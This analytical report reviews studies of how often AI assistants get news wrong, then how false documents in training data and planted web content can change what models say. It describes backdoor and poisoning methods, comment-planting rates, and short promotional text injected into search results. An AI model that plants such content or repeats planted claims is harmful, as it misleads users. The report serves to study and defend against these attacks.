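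The 271 journalists who graded the answers did not know which assistant had produced each one. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, meaning value judgements the assistant had added to its source. A problem counted as significant if it had a material effect, for example if an inaccuracy could mislead the reader. They graded over 3,000 answers, but the published percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

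Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. With minor problems included, the total rises to 81%.

The press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025), overstates the result by saying in its headline that they do so "45% of the time". An answer could count towards the 45% for giving no sources, even if all its facts were right. The 20% figure, which covers factual errors and misquotations, is a better estimate of how often the assistants got something seriously wrong.

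Many of those errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 article. Copilot may have reported the article correctly, but it treated old news as current.

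Other answers misrepresented a current source. Gemini stated that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

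### How far to trust the 45%

The average hides a large gap between one assistant and the other three.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four had similar accuracy figures, between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% and the sourcing figure about 18%.

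The prompt may partly explain Gemini's trouble with sources. The broadcasters put a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible" before each question because they wanted to see how the assistants handled their journalism. Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to NPR" and then linked to a different organisation or to nothing. The graders found such claims in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was complying with the request in words only. Most people don't name a broadcaster when they ask about the news, so Gemini's rate, and with it the average across assistants, might well be lower in everyday use.

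The request also created a risk of errors that an ordinary question would not. For example, Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. In other cases, assistants said a broadcaster had not covered a subject when it had.

Many of the broadcasters normally use technical blocks to keep AI companies away from their content, but they lifted these for the test. This worked in the assistants' favour by giving them access to more good journalism than usual.

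The broadcasters chose free versions because most people use those. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. By the time the study appeared in October, ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5. The results are now well over a year old, and they describe what a typical user got in mid-2025, not how well the best models performed.

The broadcasters that did the grading had an interest in the result. They lose readers to assistants that answer questions directly, and the EBU used the study to press regulators for action. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. Barbara Massing, director general of the German broadcaster DW, argued in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that publishers cannot go on producing good journalism without proper attribution. These interests don't make the findings false, and anyone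 can check a fact such as who was pope. But concealing the names of the assistants only prevents graders from favouring one over another, not from being hard on all of them.

No journalist used the same form to grade short explainers written by other journalists, so it is impossible to tell how much worse the assistants were than a newsroom. Some of the graders' objections rested on small distinctions. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, for instance, criticised an answer for saying that a French politician lacked "experience" when the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The EBU and BBC concede that all media organisations occasionally make the kinds of errors they looked for, but point out that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them.

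In the only comparison over time, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024, when the BBC ran a smaller test of the same assistants, to 37% in 2025. It fell even though the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. However, the organisers had to settle the second round's questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst. The share of answers with serious accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, given that there were 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

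The EBU wanted to keep repeating the research. But in July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an article in the trade publication Advanced Television about the EBU's campaign for AI regulation, still relied on the figures from October 2025. More recent evidence comes from other organisations, which used different methods.

### Newer tests of chatbots and search summaries

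The worst results come from Forum AI, a startup co-founded in 2025 by Campbell Brown, Meta's former head of news partnerships. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Forum AI also said that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

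Those two numbers imply that at least 54% of the answers failed without containing a factual error, so most of the failures were about bias or sources, where reasonable people can disagree. Some of the complaints about sources are concrete. For example, 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts, and Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data. The 90% figure deserves little weight until outsiders have checked it.

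Chatbots did much better in a second test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, wrote 30 questions that assumed a falsehood spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, chatbots corrected the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries at the top of search results did less well, but still challenged the falsehoods in most cases.

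NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search results, a baseline the EBU study lacked. Its reporters counted how often each let a falsehood pass unchallenged. Chatbots did better than the search engines, but AI summaries did worse. This matters because people see AI summaries without asking for them. The test had only thirty questions, all containing a trap, so the result is not a general error rate. Still, NPR took part in the EBU study and has the same commercial reasons as the other broadcasters to find fault with AI, which makes its favourable result for chatbots more credible.

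For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions. On many questions the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. This is another example of overgeneralisation, and it can affect what people think they are entitled to.

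Full Fact also found that chatbots sometimes answered the same question inconsistently. This is a problem for other tests too, including the EBU's, in which each broadcaster put a question to an assistant once. The variation should roughly average out over thousands of answers, but a single user asking a single question may get an answer better or worse than average.

### Short questions without search

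Companies that build models usually report a different kind of figure, the error rate on factual questions when the model cannot search. The usual test is SimpleQA. The OpenAI system card gives the share of right and wrong answers for the GPT-5 family and its predecessors. The models declined the rest, so readers can calculate how often each model was wrong when it did answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
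|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |

OpenAI calls the second column the hallucination rate. By that measure, the small nano model does better than gpt-5-thinking (31% versus 40%), but that is because it declines to answer more than half the questions. When it does answer, it is wrong about three times in four. Someone choosing a model for research would also want to see the last column.

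The February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues allows the same calculation for models from other companies. When the models were told nothing about scoring, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got a similar share of all the questions wrong, but Gemini declined to answer about 1% of them and Claude about a third. Of the answers they gave, roughly 28% of Gemini's and 45% of Claude's were wrong. Which model is more reliable depends on how much the user minds a wrong answer compared with no answer.

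### Why the rates differ so much

OpenAI's results show that gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 varies widely by test. When the images were removed from the chart questions, gpt-5-thinking failed about a tenth as often as o3. On prompts that call for long factual answers, such as biographies, it made less than a fifth as many errors. On SimpleQA, the error rate fell only from 46% to 40%. A journalist who cited just one of these results could present the newer model as a breakthrough or a disappointment.

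Error rates depend partly on how difficult the questions are. In the EBU study, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU and BBC found that assistants did worst on developing stories, complicated timelines and questions that mix fact with opinion. The study's headline figure would have been much lower if it had asked the same assistants only about settled facts.

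The definition of an error matters just as much, and a single accuracy figure cannot cover all the definitions in use. SimpleQA counts only wrong answers to questions that have one right answer. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes of tense, and Forum AI counted bias. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories because they failed on context and judgement.

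Error rates also depend on whether the assistant can search the web. Search should lower the error rate, but it also gives the model material to answer nearly every question. According to NewsGuard figures that the EBU and BBC cite, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false claims in the news in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun to search the web in real time. NewsGuard blames this change for an increase in false answers. In the EBU study, assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. Tests without search tend to measure gaps in what a model has learned, while tests with search mostly measure how well the assistant chooses and reads its sources, so a low error rate on one doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other.

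The denominator causes the most confusion. Some researchers report the share of claims that are false, and others the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. If each claim has a probability p of being false, and errors occur independently, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has about a 45% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A company could therefore accurately advertise that 98% of its assistant's claims are true, while a critic accurately complained that nearly half of its answers contain a falsehood. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misreading leads to others, so the true share would be somewhat lower. But the effect is large for long documents. The lowest rate of fabricated claims that Zhan and colleagues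 found in deep-research agents was 10%. At that rate, a report with 30 independent claims would have a 96% chance of containing at least one fabrication.

OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. One can't convert one figure into the other, because only the first includes minor errors. Both are also relative, so a reader can't work out the actual error rates from them alone. A fall of 65% could mean from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

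Finally, the graders also make mistakes. OpenAI used a language model with web access to find the errors in those conversations. When people independently checked the claims it had extracted, they agreed with it on only 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the model tended to catch more errors than the people did. That may be true, but it is the company's own judgement. For the long factual answers, the grader was o3, one of the models being compared. If o3 tended to mark its own mistakes as correct, the real gap between the two models would be wider than OpenAI reported. Because the grading is so uncertain, a difference of a few percentage points between two assistants is very weak evidence about which one to trust.

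## Can false documents in the training data change what a model says?

The error rates so far in this report come mostly from assistants that nobody was trying to mislead. Researchers have also planted both backdoors and false claims in models by inserting documents directly into their training sets. It is much less clear whether an outsider could do the same to a commercial assistant by posting text on the web, because developers filter such text before training and train the model further afterwards.

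### How a stranger's text gets into a training set

Much of the text used for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Anthropic notes that public web text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write something that may end up in a model's training data. They may not need their own website, since some pages let visitors add text.

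Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's comment would reach the training set. They did not post anything on real sites. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. On those pages, the planted text survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what survived then passed the filters for junk, language and quality. Together that gives

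0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison makes the attack look bigger than it is. It assumes that somebody comments on every page that allows it, and a planted comment averaged under 40 words, much less than a typical Wikipedia article. Spam protection could also lower the figure, and commercial developers may use different filters.

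The filters did not check for false claims, and they let through planted comments almost as often as genuine ones (5.5% against 7.2%). Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed crude poison such as gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Plausible falsehoods may therefore be harder to filter out than the kind of poison used in the best-known experiment.

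### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers studying poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

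Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the successfully poisoned models ended with increases of over 200. For every model size, 250 documents were enough to achieve this, but 100 were not. Larger models were no more resistant. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest.

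The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the number of tokens an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1% of the training text, the share used in an earlier experiment. The last row uses the estimate that NIST cites for a very large model.

| Training text | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
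|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 11 trillion tokens (not tested) | 0.000004% | about 6.5 million |

Because the attack takes a constant number of documents rather than a percentage of the training data, large models aren't protected by the sheer amount of text they learn from. A bigger dataset even helps the attacker, because it takes in more pages that strangers can edit. But the 250 documents have to get into the training set, and most attempts to put them there would fail. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who relied on comments would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. That estimate may be too low, since a short comment contains far less poisoned text than one of the documents in the experiment.

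Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may need no more poisoned documents than smaller ones because they learn from fewer examples. The behaviour they chose to test probably also helped keep the number from rising. A made-up trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so adding billions of clean tokens gives the model nothing that contradicts the poisoned documents. With a false claim about vaccines, much of the other text about vaccines would contradict it.

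### What the experiment leaves open

Only users who type the trigger would see the gibberish, whereas a false medical claim could reach anyone who asked about the subject. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) two finished assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. For Llama, this held even when the number of clean examples increased from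 1,000 to 100,000.

Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, which worked almost every time at first and slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the text, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they did not draw a general rule.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, though other researchers sometimes credit them with doing so. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for example, cites their experiment as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives that stage. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on this question inconclusive and say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

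As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public replication on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses similar poison (gibberish and a switch to French), but its scaling results are about how well models predict clean text, not whether a trigger works.

### Medical falsehoods without a trigger

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, Alber, Yang and colleagues studied false claims that need no trigger. They had GPT-3.5 write fake medical articles, added them to The Pile, a widely used training dataset, and trained models on the result. They did not poison any commercial chatbot, although the account by NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team is based, gives the impression that they put misinformation into GPT-4.

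At doses of 0.5% and 1%, the models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, more harmful content about unrelated medical subjects. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers' main result, which came from a smaller dose. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles. The effect is modest whether 4.8% means percentage points or a relative increase. The finding is worrying mainly because 2,000 articles are so easy to produce, given that the team generated 150,000 in a day.

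It is unclear how this result would scale. If the effect depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, poisoning 11 trillion tokens to the same degree would take 110 million tokens, or about 220,000 articles of the same length. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles, 2,000 would still be enough. The 250-document experiment can't settle this, because its training data had no true documents that contradicted the poisoned ones.

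Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models. Such benchmarks cover a broad range of questions, so they can miss an attack on a narrow subject. In a different experiment, described in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. The models' scores on a general knowledge test of about 14,000 questions differed by only 0.31 percentage points, which could be chance.

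Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking the model's claims against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. In their test, the check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, also reports the check's precision and F1 score, which imply that about one in five flagged outputs was harmless. That share would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. A knowledge graph can also confirm only relationships that someone has entered, so the check might reject a correct statement about a new treatment. But it works even if no one knows how, or whether, the model was poisoned.

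### Teaching a model a false fact

Other researchers have deliberately trained models on false facts to test how firmly they can be implanted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, not 350°F.

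The model also applied the claim when asked to write software for a smart oven, and it usually kept asserting plausible falsehoods when a second model pointed out contradictions. More reasoning time made little difference. False facts supplied only in the prompt were much easier to correct. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same result even for models specially trained to accept facts from the prompt.

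The effect typically appeared at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, far more than the gibberish backdoor needed. It also depended on how plausible the false claim was. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

This is good evidence that a model can absorb a false fact, but weaker evidence that an outsider could plant one. The documents came after the model's training as an assistant, with no later training to correct them, whereas a poisoner's documents would normally come before the assistant training. Such concentrated training on false documents may also be easier to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used the cake claim and four other falsehoods, finds signs of this training inside the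 model.

Graf and colleagues tested the more realistic order by first training models from scratch on text that included comments favouring one brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault, and then training them as assistants on clean data. When the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After assistant training, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

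At a dose of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. Commercial models would keep very little if that trend continued, but all these models were tiny by current standards. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, though the results may differ because researchers planted that backdoor after pretraining.

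### How a planted claim gets into a summary

Asking a model directly about a planted claim is a poor way to find out how much harm the claim will do. Tian and Rizoiu showed this with misinformation about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires, but Facebook users posted that 183 arsonists had been arrested.

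The researchers continued training a model on text that included 100 passages based on the false posts, about 1.8% of the total, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings. The model stated that police had arrested people for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The claim appeared most often in briefings, in 7 of 9. Most of the requests did not mention arson, so the test is close to what a user would experience when a false story appears in a summary without anyone asking about it. The samples are small, however, and results varied between training runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12.

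Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether planted facts affect decisions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A fixed program asked each model yes-or-no questions and used the answers to pick the capital from eight cities. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 96 to 100% of the time, but the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Direct questions could also miss harm. At a lower dose of false statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital for some countries when asked directly, but those countries accounted for 38 of the 81 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one.

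### Do true documents outvote false ones?

False documents in the training data can change what a model says to some extent. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 simple facts, varying how much of the text was false. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time when 10% of the text was false, 27 to 33% of the time when half was false, and over 55% of the time when at least 90% was false. The abstract gives the last figure for the whole range from 50 to 100%, which overstates the effect of an even split.

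Even when all the new text was false, the false answer never exceeded about 64%, presumably because what the models had learned earlier still had some influence. In a real attack, the true documents would include everything in the original training text, so a small campaign about a famous fact should have little effect.

But the number of documents is not all that matters. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes experiments in which right and wrong answers appeared equally often. When the errors followed a pattern the model could learn, the right answer's share of the probability fell from about 5 points above an even split to 7 below, although the right answer was still more likely than the specific wrong answer in the training text. This suggests that a campaign that repeats one consistent story has an advantage over honest mistakes, which tend to differ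 from one another.

A document's style may also affect how readily a model learns a false claim from it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when texts conflict, models learn more readily from formal ones with few spelling mistakes. Slocum and colleagues found that attributing a false claim to well-known people and institutions made no difference, but that replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat weakened the effect. A fake research article would therefore influence a model more than a rant would, even if the article named no reputable source.

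Obscure subjects are more vulnerable because the training data contains fewer true documents about them. Suppose an attacker adds 2,000 false documents on a subject to a training set. If the set also contains a million true documents on that subject, the false ones make up 0.2% of the total. If it contains only 200 true ones, as might be the case for TechCorp's third quarter, the false ones make up 91%. The attacker may still need thousands of documents, because a model can fail to learn a claim that appears only a few times in its training data.

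The experiments only partly support this reasoning. Slocum and colleagues found it easiest to teach models claims about events after their original training, which no earlier text contradicted, but the models already considered many of those claims plausible. Churina and colleagues found that well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is evidence against obscure knowledge being inherently easier to change. However, they controlled the proportion of false text for every fact, which removed the disadvantage that obscure subjects have on the web. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little text online to have the same disadvantage, because an attacker could write a larger share of the available text, but they tested only English.

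## Can a planted web page change what an assistant reports?

Retrieval poisoning avoids the filters and later training that can weaken the effect of poisoned training data. An assistant with web search reads pages while it is answering, so a change to a page can affect the answer as soon as the search engine has indexed it. The attacker doesn't need to have access to the model or know which model it is.

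A planted page can change what an assistant reports only if the assistant retrieves the page and the model then accepts its claim. Published success rates vary widely, partly because some researchers tested both steps and others gave the page directly to the model.

In PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025, a system answered questions from a closed collection of documents. A small number of texts planted in the collection could make it give the attacker's answer to chosen questions. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, point out that such attacks assume the attacker knows the question, can study the software that selects the documents, and has to influence only one search. On the open web, a deep-research agent writes its own queries, a commercial search engine ranks the results, and the agent may search dozens of times, so a single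 planted comment might seem unlikely to affect the report.

### The same few pages keep turning up

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech found that a planted web page often doesn't change what an assistant reports. They put 176 questions to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The questions were close variations on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a good brunch.

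Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were user-generated pages, on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia where members of the public can add text. Reddit alone supplied more than half of these. The agents also returned to the same pages. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved some user-generated page for two or more questions, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set that compared products. An attacker can therefore add text to a page that already ranks well, without having to predict anyone's exact question or push a new page up the search rankings.

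The researchers chose topics where people value other users' advice and where manipulation could be profitable. For weight-loss supplements, almost no user-generated pages recurred, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results. The 17 to 23% figure is therefore not an estimate for web searches in general.

### What thirteen words did to the reports

Zhang and colleagues posted nothing online. Their software intercepted genuine search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words, promoting a fictitious business or product, to the excerpt from one recurring page. If the agent's own searches didn't turn up that page, the addition never reached it, so the experiment covered both hurdles. The researchers write the result as

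Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E]

where E means that the agent received the altered page and M that its report mentioned the promoted name. Pr[M | E] is the probability of a mention among only those runs in which the agent received the page. Co-STORM received it in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the name in 50.6% of those, which gives

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

or about 31% of all reports.

| Agent | Received the altered page | Mentioned the name, if it received the page | Mentioned the name, all runs | Cited the altered page, all runs |
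|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% | 61% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% | 55% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% | 34% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51% of the reports cited the planted content, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. In the detailed results, however, that range is the share of reports that mentioned the name, counting only runs in which the agent saw the page. Over all runs, 22 to 37% of reports mentioned the name. More reports cited the altered page (34 to 61%), but a report can cite the page for its genuine comments without repeating the planted one.

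Thirteen words make up about half of a typical search excerpt, so they are prominent. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, with longer planted text added to each of three pages. The planted text then made up only 0.5 to 4% of everything they retrieved, but they still mentioned the name in 30 to 53% of the runs in which they received it, or 18 to 31% of all runs. Even a large amount of genuine text around the planted text evidently does little to protect the reader.

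The subject also made a difference. Among runs that received the altered page, STORM mentioned a fictitious roadside-assistance company in all of them and Co-STORM in two thirds. STORM never mentioned a fictitious cryptocurrency in such runs, and Co-STORM did in 30% of them. The researchers suspect that the model is more likely to discount claims about an unknown cryptocurrency. Each of these figures comes from only a handful of runs.

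After an early draft drew publicity, moderators of a supplements forum said that people were already trying to plant such content there. Zhang and colleagues then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts in communities about supplements, many about substances that US regulators have not approved. The agent received the altered page in 99 runs, and 46 reports named a compound that doesn't exist. That is 10% of all reports and 46% of those in which the agent received the page. The researchers call these recommendations, but they counted mentions. Using questions from Reddit presumably also made Reddit pages more likely to turn up than they would be for the average person asking about supplements.

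### Three defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from using eight platforms that host such pages and had a language model grade the reports from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.30 to 4.26, and reports contained about two fewer citations. The abstract calls this a loss of quality, which is too strong for a drop of 0.04 points. The researchers argue that the grades mainly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for some questions, such as one about brunch, but they haven't shown it. A blocklist also covers only the sites somebody thought to include, which is a more serious weakness.

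The team also tried to filter out suspicious text before the agent read it. Some earlier attacks relied on garbled text, which filters can recognise by its high perplexity. The planted text here was more fluent than the real comments, so such a filter would discard the real comments first. The three detection methods scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Having a language model screen each item might work better. The team did not test this, but estimated that it would take 33 to 61% more model calls to check every page, or 7 to 11% more to check only user-generated pages.

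The third defence looked for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found the two more alike than pairs of clean reports from the same topic. But the clean reports in each pair answered different questions, so they would naturally differ. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer comparison. Manipulation is probably still hard to detect this way, because one added recommendation barely changes a long report. An ordinary user also has no clean version to compare the report with.

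### Once the page is in front of the model

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 models respond when an unreliable website is already among their search results. They used 300 cases, split evenly between misinformation, prompt injection, advertising, bias and harmful output. Each case paired an innocent question with one unreliable website written by a language model. The researchers added the website to genuine results for the first search only, so an agent that kept looking had a chance to correct itself.

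The highest rate of unsafe answers in the study was 90.5%, from GPT-4.1-mini when it was given the results of one search. The team kept a case only if a baseline agent answered safely without the website but could be misled by it. The rate is therefore useful to developers as a measure of how badly a weak set-up can do on difficult cases, but it doesn't estimate the risk in an average search. Hard-to-verify misinformation was the most dangerous of the five categories, ahead of prompt injection. Reminding the model to be careful helped only a little.

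An agent can also find a false page that no attacker planted. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when an agent comes across a credible document that is wrong. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and generated documents supporting it. They ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. They counted a failure only if the report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

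Agents never endorsed the conclusion without the documents, but they did so in 54.7% of reports when one document was present. Adding more documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three, and their rank in the search results hardly affected it. Presentation had a larger effect. The rate was 61.0% when the documents looked like research papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Attributing them to a low-authority institution instead of a high-authority one lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Such attributions made no difference in the training experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

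The test included only documents that five models with web search had each classified as misleading. Three of those models also ran the agents. They could identify the falsehood when that was their whole task, but accepted it while writing a report about something else.

Zhu and colleagues tried to use this ability as a defence. With DeerFlow, 60 to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to verify important claims lowered the range to 37 to 57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20 to 58%. Using both gave 15 to 62%, so for one model the combination was worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same pool of documents as the first, so it could find the false one again and take it as confirmation.

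### When false sources support each other

People often check a claim by looking for other evidence that supports it. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that evidence is also fake. They collected 72,039 real web pages about consumer products and added 770 pages promoting brands that don't exist. In the first version of the test, the planted pages only asserted that a brand was good. In the second, they made the claim within a natural-looking guide or review. In the third, they backed it with apparent ratings, certificates and test reports. The number of planted pages was the same in each version.

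Ten models answered 120 shopping questions in each version, both with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned them about poisoned content. The table shows how often five of them recommended a fictitious brand, counting weak endorsements such as "worth considering". The rates include only cases where the model came across the brand on a planted page.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim with fake evidence | Claim with fake evidence, model warned |
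|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 47% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% | 36% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59% | 65% | 47% |

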